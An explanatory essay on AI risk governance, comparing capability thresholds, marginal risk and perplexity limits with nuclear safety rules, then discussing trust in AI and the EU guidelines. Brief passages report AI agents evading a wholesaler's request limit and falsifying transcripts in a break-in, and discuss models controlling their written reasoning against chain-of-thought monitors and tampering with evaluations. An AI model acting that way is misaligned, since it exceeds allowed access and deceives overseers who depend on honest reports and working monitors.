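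They also compare such calls with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded more research in order to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but it doesn't show that they are doing so here. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was denying it. There is no comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. The point about disclosure is stronger, since it holds even if everyone is sincere.

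### Acting without settling the argument

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of these in full and five in part, while Britain had only one, a government AI institute.

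Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers their staff notice, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that looks for risks and records them can therefore end up worse off than one that doesn't look. If every developer has to keep such records, companies no longer gain an advantage by not looking.

Casper and colleagues argue that process rules aren't too burdensome because leading developers already promise to do much of what they require. If disclosure leads to stricter rules, they argue, lawmakers will be acting on evidence, which is what their opponents asked for. They also defend using computation to decide which developers must register, saying the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. However, Kaplan's figure suggests that the most capable models may never appear on the register. A bigger limitation is that we can learn little from records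 of common incidents about disasters that have never happened, and process rules don't stop a disaster in the meantime.

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain ability, its developer will put certain safeguards in place before going further. It lets people who disagree about when the ability will arrive agree on a plan, since someone who thinks it is decades away loses little by signing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these contain such commitments.

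However, the safeguards have to be ready when the ability appears. If a developer needs six months to build a safeguard and the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months, the developer has to start when its models are at about a third of the agreed level. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for reasons like this. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, found that company frameworks often don't include one.

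Kapoor and colleagues would focus less on the models. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding and recovering from harm. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The rule that accounts clerks must phone the chief executive back before making a transfer is a resilience measure, and it would have been worth having even if AI had not affected the risk of fraud.

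Resilience is useful under radical uncertainty because a hospital with spare capacity and offline backups can cope with many kinds of disaster, including some nobody has thought of. It works less well against harms that are too fast or too large to recover from. Work on it also has to start early, because vaccine factories and secure power grids take years to build, and governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

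### How British nuclear regulators set a limit

All these approaches eventually require someone to decide how much risk is too much. Nuclear regulators have done so for decades. Ziosi and colleagues report that those in Britain treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures apply to an individual, such as someone who lives near a power station.

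Between the two limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators submit a safety case that lists the hazards and shows that reducing the risk further would cost disproportionately more than it is worth. The regulator judges each site separately.

Suppose 50,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying because of it, which means an expected 0.5 deaths a year. A new filter would halve the risk and last 20 years, so it would save five lives on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £10 million. At a cost of £15 million, the filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But British courts have held that an operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the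 operator would probably have to buy the filter at £15 million but not at £500 million.

Regulators can't simply copy these limits for AI. If everyone in the world faced a risk of death from AI of just under 1 in 10,000 a year, about 800,000 people would die each year. Even at 1 in a million, about 8,000 would die. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds a limit for large accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years at a single industrial site.

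### Who may expose whom to risk

The same British guidance caps workers' risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the ceiling for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. This difference would be hard to explain if only the number of deaths mattered.

Expected-benefit reasoning counts only totals, comparing the expected harm of an activity with its expected benefit. For example, an AI system might speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 a year, so the system saves an expected 90,000 lives a year on balance, and by this reasoning its developer should release it.

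The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this kind of adding up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that the objections to a principle must come from individuals. In his example, a technician is trapped and in great pain in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Scanlon thought the station should interrupt the broadcast to rescue the technician, however many viewers would be annoyed, because no single viewer has an objection as serious as the technician's.

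The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson applied a similar idea to risk in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from the claim that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override that right if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each gains from being allowed to drive.

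On these views, whether the medical AI system is acceptable depends on who gets the medicines. The disaster gives each of the world's 8 billion people a 1 in 800,000 chance of death per year. If everyone shares the medicines equally, they also lower each person's yearly chance of death by 1 in 80,000, and no one seems to have grounds for complaint. If only the richest billion people get them, the other seven billion bear the risk without benefiting. A developer that relied on expected benefit would treat the two cases the same if the total number of lives saved were the same.

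Critics of a right against risk usually object that almost every useful activity puts some bystander at risk, so the right would forbid flying and delivering food. Hansson's condition of mutual benefit answers much of this objection, but Scanlon's followers disagree about the rest. Some think that a person has only a tiny objection to a 1 in 800,000 chance of death, and that a ban on flying would burden others far more. Others think the relevant objection belongs to the person who eventually dies, and is as serious as an objection can be.

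Neither answer accounts for whether people die one at a time or all at once. The medical system's risk to each individual is close to the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable. But if regulators tightened the limit on large accidents in proportion to the number of deaths, they would allow a disaster that kills 10 million people only once in a billion years, and the system's risk would be a million times too high. Regulators probably shouldn't extend a rule for single factories that far, but whether the system seems safe enough depends heavily on whether they consider the risk to each individual or the chance of a disaster.

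Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide what level of risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet it. For AI, that decision is still left mainly to the companies' own judgement. The EU AI Act requires the remaining risk of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", but it gives no figure. Amodei has written that AI risks can never be zero but that the right choices can make them "very small", in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. People who live near a power station can hold its operator to a limit of 1 in 10,000, but "very small" is too vague to enforce against an AI company.

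### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, instead of the risk limits a nuclear regulator would use. Ziosi and colleagues describe two main forms. Meta may withhold a model or stop developing it if it reaches a threshold, while Anthropic and OpenAI set a series of thresholds with stricter safety and security standards at each level.

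Companies prefer these thresholds partly because they can test a model's abilities, whereas the probability of an attack depends on criminals, police and laboratories outside their control. But the risk can change while the threshold stays the same. If companies that sell made-to-order DNA stopped checking their customers, a model of unchanged ability would become more dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues add that thresholds are poorly suited to harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which ability tests do not reveal. For example, a system can discriminate without being especially capable.

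Frameworks also tend to treat each risk separately. If a company accepts up to a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of ten independent areas, it could release a model with about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help make known types of chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in a post that month, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

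Neither decision is an estimate of how likely an attack is. Anthropic also sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to any subscriber as Fable 5.2, so the risk depends on access and safeguards as well as the model's ability.

The decisions also depend on who has the burden of proof. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that a model would help a novice make a weapon. The trial with biology novices was too small to show whether those safeguards had been necessary, and by the time its results came out in February 2026, companies were concerned with newer models.

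Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress raises the same difficulty. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range extends both below and above the threshold, neither Anthropic nor its critics could prove their case if the burden of proof fell on them.

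### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline. On this view, withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. European transport regulators have a similar principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones.

The comparison depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use several. Some compare a model with what people can do unaided or with an earlier state of the world, and others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's.

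Suppose that five developers release models one after another, and each adds 10% to the level of risk left by the one before. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk of 10%. But the total is now

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

times the original level, an increase of 61%. If the developers had all agreed never to add more than 20%, every release would have passed. Measured against the original level, the second release would already have failed, because 1.1² = 1.21. After 15 such releases, the risk would be more than four times the original level. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

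A company can argue that releasing a model adds little risk because competitors already offer similar ones. This argument is sound for one company considering one release, but every company can make it, so together they can reach a level of risk that none of them would have accepted in a single step. The argument also assumes that an extra source of help adds nothing, but a criminal refused by one chatbot can try the next, so each new model is another chance for safeguards to fail.

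A fixed baseline, such as the risk at the end of 2022, would solve the arithmetic problem. But it would be hard to measure, because researchers would need to know what novices could do without AI, and ordinary internet searches now return answers written by AI. Regulators could instead limit total risk, as they do for nuclear plants, but they would then need estimates of total risk, which companies turned to marginal risk to avoid making.

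### A limit based on prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that does not require anyone to name a harm. His post, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concerns how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

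loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%, began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

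Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down as it works. This is an if-then commitment with an unusual condition. A capability threshold for biology protects only against biological dangers. Pachocki believes that new abilities mostly emerge from better prediction, which perplexity measures. If he is right, a limit on perplexity would also cover abilities nobody has thought of.

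On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anthropic's reply came four days later from Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's older models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

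| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

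Kaplan also objects that companies could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

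The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 counts against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose such a limit. He himself listed progress outside pre-training as a weakness of the measure, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data. The objection about incentives is harder to answer, because it applies to any limit that is stricter on one stage of training than another. Kaplan would also track models' abilities after training, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, and would have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor.

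Pachocki's milestone may also become harder to reach as loss falls. Kaplan acknowledges that models with stronger pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. He still thinks developers can catch specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with evaluations, if they also strengthen the monitoring models. Nobody knows how likely harm is at a loss of 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear at that loss either, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

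## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Very few users of AI systems can check a loss figure or a company's safety framework. They depend on developers, regulators and testers to do it, and companies and governments usually call that dependence trust. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, and several think that trusting an AI system is impossible.

### A clock, a thief and a friend

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) quotes this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. It covers people, objects and natural processes. Someone who leaves for the station when the kitchen clock shows eight relies on the clock. Police officers who leave an expensive bicycle unlocked, with a tracker in its frame, rely on a thief's greed. Someone who gives a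 friend a spare key relies on the friend not to read the diary in the drawer.

A person may rely on a clock to keep time, police officers lying in wait may rely on a thief to turn up, and the owner of a diary may rely on a friend not to read it. Most philosophers would say that only the diary's owner trusts anybody. If the friend reads the diary, the owner has been betrayed, whereas the clock's owner is only disappointed if it stops, and the officers can't complain that the thief let them down by staying away.

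Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust. It differs from being trusted, since a friend can deserve trust without ever being given a key, and a con artist can win trust without deserving it. Trust is warranted when it has a good basis, but even good evidence can lead someone to trust an untrustworthy person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when the danger in it is small and well-grounded when there is none. If a friend behaves perfectly for ten years and reads the owner's diary in the eleventh, the owner's trust was justified but never well-grounded.

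In 2021, the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed a test for whether a user's trust in an AI system is warranted. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system worse would reduce the trust. For example, a patient might trust a medicines chatbot because of its friendly tone. If the developer secretly replaced the model with a worse one that had the same tone, the patient would trust it just as much. The patient's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the original chatbot is excellent.

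### Good will, interests and evidence

Much of the modern debate goes back to 1986, when the philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, described trust as reliance on another person's good will. Her first definition of trust was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People can rely on someone without trusting them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, but if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them without letting them down. Similarly, after somebody poisons the food in a shop, customers may keep buying there because security guards deter poisoners and the shopkeeper wants to make a profit. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also think the shopkeeper doesn't want them to come to harm.

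She also thought of trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. People trust a babysitter with a child, and the babysitter has some discretion in how to look after them. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple is untrustworthy, even if they meant well, because nobody entrusted them with the nursery's colour.

The political scientist Russell Hardin explained trust by interests rather than good will. In a 2002 passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that he trusts you because you value your relationship with him and therefore have your own reasons to take his interests seriously. This explains how people can trust a plumber who hopes for more work next year, but not why someone would keep a promise to a dying friend when nobody else knows of it, since that relationship is about to end.

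Philosophers who doubt that AI can be trustworthy often cite Hardin too. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, quotes Hardin's remark that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

Onora O'Neill, a philosopher and member of the British House of Lords, focused on the evidence people use to decide whom to trust. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), she called the aim of having more trust "stupid". She argued that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't, and that they look for reliability, competence and honesty in the matter at hand.

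Hypothetical figures for the medicines chatbot show why the difference matters. The chatbot gives one dangerously wrong answer to 10,000 questions about adults' doses, and ten to 1,000 questions about children's doses. If users check a random half of all answers with a pharmacist, they make 5,500 checks and miss five or six dangerous answers on average. If they check only the answers about children, they make 1,000 checks and miss one. Users who check only the children's answers trust the chatbot more overall than those who check at random, and come to less harm, but only because somebody told them where it fails. A campaign that persuaded everyone to trust the chatbot would leave all eleven dangerous answers undetected.

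### The argument that nobody can trust AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, builds his argument on a definition of trust in five parts. When A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, thinks B competent, is vulnerable to what B does, may feel betrayed if B fails, and believes that B acts from good will or from a commitment to A. AI can meet the first three conditions. On the other two, Ryan argues roughly as follows:

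1. Trusting someone, as opposed to relying on them, requires them to be capable of good will or of bearing responsibility.
2. AI has no good will, because it feels nothing and the fact that somebody is counting on it cannot move it.
3. AI cannot bear responsibility, because it isn't a suitable target for blame.
4. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it.

On this view, neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI, just as numbers have no colour. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people who should answer for it.

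Some philosophers reject the first premise and treat trust as a confident prediction. Ryan answers with a case from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

Zanotti and colleagues describe a less demanding notion of trust for medical AI, proposed by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues. On this account, a doctor trusts a system when willing to rely on it without gathering more information about how well it works. Trust in this sense is easy to observe, but the account handles Potter's case badly, because staff who stop watching their employer when they know the courts are watching him would count as trusting him.

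Zanotti and colleagues suggest treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a shared core. Trust in AI, on their account, is reliance plus a judgement about the values built into the system's design and use. Suppose the employer's ranking tool reproduces the company's past hiring decisions with perfect accuracy. The tool is reliable, but if those decisions were prejudiced, hardly anyone would call it trustworthy, so "trustworthy" means something more than "reliable". Ryan could reply that people are really judging the employer. The two sides would then agree about the facts but disagree about whether the label applies to the tool or its owner.

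The label "trustworthy" could still affect whom people blame. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. That fits Ryan's worry, but it doesn't show that the label causes the difference.

A common reply to the second premise is that people trust courts and hospitals, which have no feelings either. Ryan accepts that people can trust organisations, or the people in them. On his account, users of the auction site eBay rely on its software and trust the company. This does not show that anyone can trust the software, and people sometimes have little reason to trust the organisations behind it either. On Hardin's account, a developer that wants its subscribers to renew has a reason to take their interests seriously. But a rejected job applicant is not a customer of the employer or the developer, and neither has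 much to gain from taking the applicant's interests seriously. If somebody has altered an open-weight model and posted it anonymously, users may not be able to identify anyone to trust.

AI agents make the second premise harder to defend. A hypothetical agent with access to a company's bank card might say that it will ask before spending more than €100, and do so for months. Unlike a clock, it has the kind of discretion that Baier said people entrust to one another. It can also fail as the babysitter did, by doing more than anyone asked. The shop owner's agent failed this way when it got round the wholesaler's limit on requests. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, and he described artificial agents as following criteria that people set in their design. That description doesn't fit models whose behaviour emerges from training. Starke and colleagues, cited by Zanotti and colleagues, use a weaker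 notion of intention that could apply to artificial systems.

An agent's stated commitment is evidence of what it will do, but it may be poor evidence, since some agents in the July break-in falsified parts of the transcripts.

The third premise is stronger. If the agent breaks its word and spends €5,000, it can't repay the money or lose its job, and another copy of it may have no record of the promise. Somebody else has to answer for it. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund for bereaved travellers, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. Customers can trust a company that honours its agent's promises much as they trust one that honours its clerks' promises. Ryan's conclusion therefore holds for now, but more because the agent can't take responsibility than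 because it lacks feelings.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to promote "trustworthy" AI. According to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, the Commission equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned uses whose risks it classified as unacceptable and required any risk remaining in a high-risk system to be acceptable. It relied on assessments before sale to ensure a high level of trustworthiness.

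Laux and colleagues object that judging acceptability is a judgement about values, and that the proposal left it mostly to providers, who want to sell their systems. It gave no defined role to the people a system makes decisions about. Outside assessors would examine some systems, but the provider could choose the assessor and would pay the fee, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. Laux and colleagues also think that trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing checks, communication and accountability, so no assessment before sale can establish it once and for all.

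The best defence of how the EU AI Act uses "trustworthy" starts from the fact that patients can't inspect every AI tool, just as they can't inspect the factory that makes their pills. In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, Ho and Caals (2024) argue that the Act divides the work of checking these tools among providers, deployers, governments and regulators. Its legal requirements act as "proxies" for trustworthiness. On their reading, trustworthiness belongs to the whole arrangement and doesn't depend on a machine's good will. Lawmakers can't mandate good will, but they can require records and human oversight and punish those who don't comply.

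This is a good reason to have such rules, but one of Ho and Caals's own examples counts against equating compliance with trustworthiness. Patients may not trust a healthcare facility with comprehensive, up-to-date procedures if they doubt that the staff care about them or will apply the procedures faithfully.

Two hypothetical systems help test the equation. In the first, a city's housing office uses AI to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. Each year it mistakenly delays 20 of 10,000 requests by a day before staff correct the error. The office has told nobody about the system, and tenants can't opt out. The risk is surely acceptable, but tenants who don't know about the system haven't accepted any vulnerability to it, so in Baier's sense they don't trust it.

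The sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew a related distinction between risk, which comes from a person's own decision, and danger, which comes from outside. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*. The housing office takes a risk and the tenants face a danger, so for Luhmann it makes no sense to expect their trust.

A defender of the Act can reply that a waterworks can deserve trust even though most people never agreed to how their tap water is treated. Lack of consent is therefore not decisive. A better test, suggested by Baier, is whether the trust would survive if both sides became fully aware of it. If tenants learned of the system and did not mind, the office's silence would be a minor fault. If the office kept quiet because it expected objections, tenants would have a reason to distrust it however accurate the system was.

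In the second case, a hospital offers an experimental system that sets chemotherapy doses for patients with an otherwise fatal cancer. The hospital tells patients that one in twenty has suffered serious harm, publishes every failure and lets them return to ordinary treatment whenever they like. The hospital may well be trustworthy by O'Neill's criteria. An assessor applying the Act might agree, because a risk that would be unacceptable in a shopping assistant can be acceptable in a treatment for a fatal disease.

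Openness alone would not be enough for trustworthiness. A company could sell teenagers a companion chatbot and state that one user in twenty becomes seriously distressed. Parents could believe that figure and still be foolish to trust the company with their children. Defining trustworthiness as acceptable risk gives the right answer about this company but an incomplete one about the housing office, so acceptable risk works better as one condition of trustworthiness than as its definition.

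### What people trust and what deserves it

Many people appear to rely on AI without saying they trust it. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly. Among employees who used it at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

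The answers are also weak evidence of whether the systems deserve trust. The share willing to trust AI was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, although people in both often use the same companies' models. In countries the team had also surveyed before ChatGPT's release in 2022, trust had fallen while the models had become much more capable. O'Neill has criticised such general questions because people trust particular parties in particular matters, and an average doesn't show which ones.

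Experiments can be more specific, but their results conflict. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on AI in public services up to April 2022 and found 33 empirical papers, none of which had participants from the EU. In one experiment, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to an expert's on forecasts of political events and reoffending. In another, Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones.

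Some of these findings show that trust and trustworthiness can change independently. In a Japanese experiment on plans for nursing care, people were more likely to trust plans prepared with AI when assured that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human had little or no influence. Conversely, Britain began requiring detailed annual reports on animal experiments to make scientists more accountable, but O'Neill has written that the reports seemed only to increase public mistrust.

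Researchers also often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, searched the papers of two leading AI ethics conferences for the word "trustworthiness" and selected 43 for close study. They found seven meanings of the word, including transparency about how a system works, compliance with audits, fairness, technical reliability and how human the system seems. Transparency came up in 21 of the papers, while safety and reliability came up in only three each.

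Several of the studies measured trustworthiness by how often participants agreed with the AI's answer. If participants accept every answer, the AI scores 100% on that measure, whether it is right 99% of the time or 60%. In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers did not explicitly verify or validate their claims about trustworthiness. Five of the other nine used surveys, which mostly record people's opinions of a system. The review covers only two conferences, so its findings may not apply to computer science in general, but one would expect researchers at these conferences to use the word "trustworthiness" most carefully.

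### Healthy distrust

If trust should follow the evidence, some systems should get less of it. Paaßen and colleagues describe a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' future illnesses and raises premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. A customer may still be right to distrust it, because the insurer earns more when the system overestimates, because the customer can't see how it works, or because a machine should not make such decisions at all. The first reason holds even if the insurer has never overcharged anyone. The insurer has a reason to act against the customer's interests, which is the opposite of what Hardin's account requires for trust.

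Paaßen and colleagues call this healthy distrust. They don't see it as the opposite of trust, because a person can both trust and distrust the same system. A radiologist can trust a program trained on adults' scans to find tumours in adults, but distrust it on children's scans. Groups that have suffered discrimination may also have good reason to doubt certificates that satisfy everyone else.

But distrust can also lead people to reject true information. Paaßen and colleagues cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who found that it has this effect even as it makes people better at resisting false information. Pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate mainly helps people who already know something about the subject, and those who ask an AI system for advice often don't. Partly for this reason, Paaßen and colleagues want healthy distrust to go beyond private attitudes and include citizens questioning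 whether an insurer should automate such decisions at all.

They don't make clear how to tell healthy distrust from the ordinary kind, and people who refuse safe vaccines also consider their distrust healthy. Reversing Jacovi's test for warranted trust can help. Suppose the insurer let an independent doctor overturn its scores. If a customer's distrust then fell, it was a response to something real about the insurer. If nothing the insurer did could reduce the distrust, it probably has another source. The test doesn't suit customers who think no machine should set premiums, because they would object however well the insurer behaved.

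## Ethical principles for trustworthy AI

Some customers think machines should never set insurance premiums and want the practice banned. Some of the experts who drafted the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* also wanted to ban certain uses of AI. The version published in April 2019 instead lists requirements that any AI system should meet and does not list any forbidden uses.

### Who wrote the European guidelines

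The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 and asked for guidelines within nine months. Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that its 52 members came from 28 countries. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 members from companies and lobbying associations combined, half of the group.

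Smuha answers that industry couldn't impose its views, because the group had to adopt the text by consensus and any member could write a dissent, though none did. But consensus also lets a bloc keep a sentence out of the document, which suits members who want fewer commitments.

The group first used the term "trusted AI". The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* reports that some experts preferred "trustworthy", since developers would have to show good results before anyone trusted them. The draft of December 2018 drew more than 500 comments in six weeks. Some commenters objected, much as Ryan does, that trust exists only between people. The group replied in the final version that "trustworthy" covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the software, which answers much of the objection.

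### From a right to a requirement

Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful systems comply with existing law. Ethical systems respect values that the law may not yet protect. Robust systems work reliably, technically and in their social setting, because systems built with good intentions can still do harm. The draft had combined law and ethics in one component, but the group separated them because commenters feared that ethics would be used as a substitute for law.

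The four ethical principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out how a system reaches its results and who answers for it. The AI HLEG presented the principles as following from fundamental rights, but its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* show another source. The AI4People project had condensed 45 principles from earlier documents into the four that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for medicine, and then added explicability. The group adopted all five and later dropped beneficence, or "do good". It therefore had the principles before it matched them to rights. The draft makes a similar point in an example that runs from dignity to autonomy to informed consent, noting that values often come before rights or principles.

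The draft also had ten requirements. The group merged four pairs of them and added societal and environmental well-being, which makes seven.

| Requirement | Principle behind it | What it could mean for the employer's ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | A recruiter can overrule the ranking |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | The same application gets the same rank twice |
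| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Nobody reuses the applications for other purposes |
| Transparency | Explicability | Applicants know that software ranked them |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Women are not ranked lower for being women |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | The employer considers the effect on local jobs |
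| Accountability | Fairness | Outsiders can audit the tool and applicants can complain |

The links in the middle column are loose. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviews 183 publications and identifies six requirements. It puts accountability under the prevention of harm instead of fairness, and treats well-being as background to the rest.

Human oversight shows what can be lost in moving from a freedom to a principle and then to a requirement. The starting point is freedom of the individual, which the draft explains as people remaining free to make decisions about their own lives. The principle of autonomy follows from this and holds that people who deal with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". The oversight requirement can then be met in three ways. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision,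 a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when necessary, and a human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system.

If a recruiter needs three minutes to read an application, reading all 1,000 takes 50 hours and reading only the top 100 takes five. Also reading a random 50 of the 900 rejected applications, as monitoring, brings the five hours to seven and a half. If 18 of the rejected applicants were better than people on the shortlist, that sample would have about a 36% chance of missing all of them. An employer could describe any of these three approaches as human oversight. The guidelines call for more testing and stricter governance where there is less oversight, but they leave the choice of approach to whoever runs the system.

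In the draft, the principle of autonomy included a right to opt out of AI decisions. The final version offers people the option of dealing with a human only where fundamental rights require it. The focus has also shifted from the freedom of the applicant, who holds the right and wants some say over a decision that affects their life, to that of the recruiter, who now exercises control.

### Lists from the OECD, UNESCO, the United States and China

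The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed them. The OECD also reports that leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

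In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its ten principles include public understanding of AI, and it rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time.

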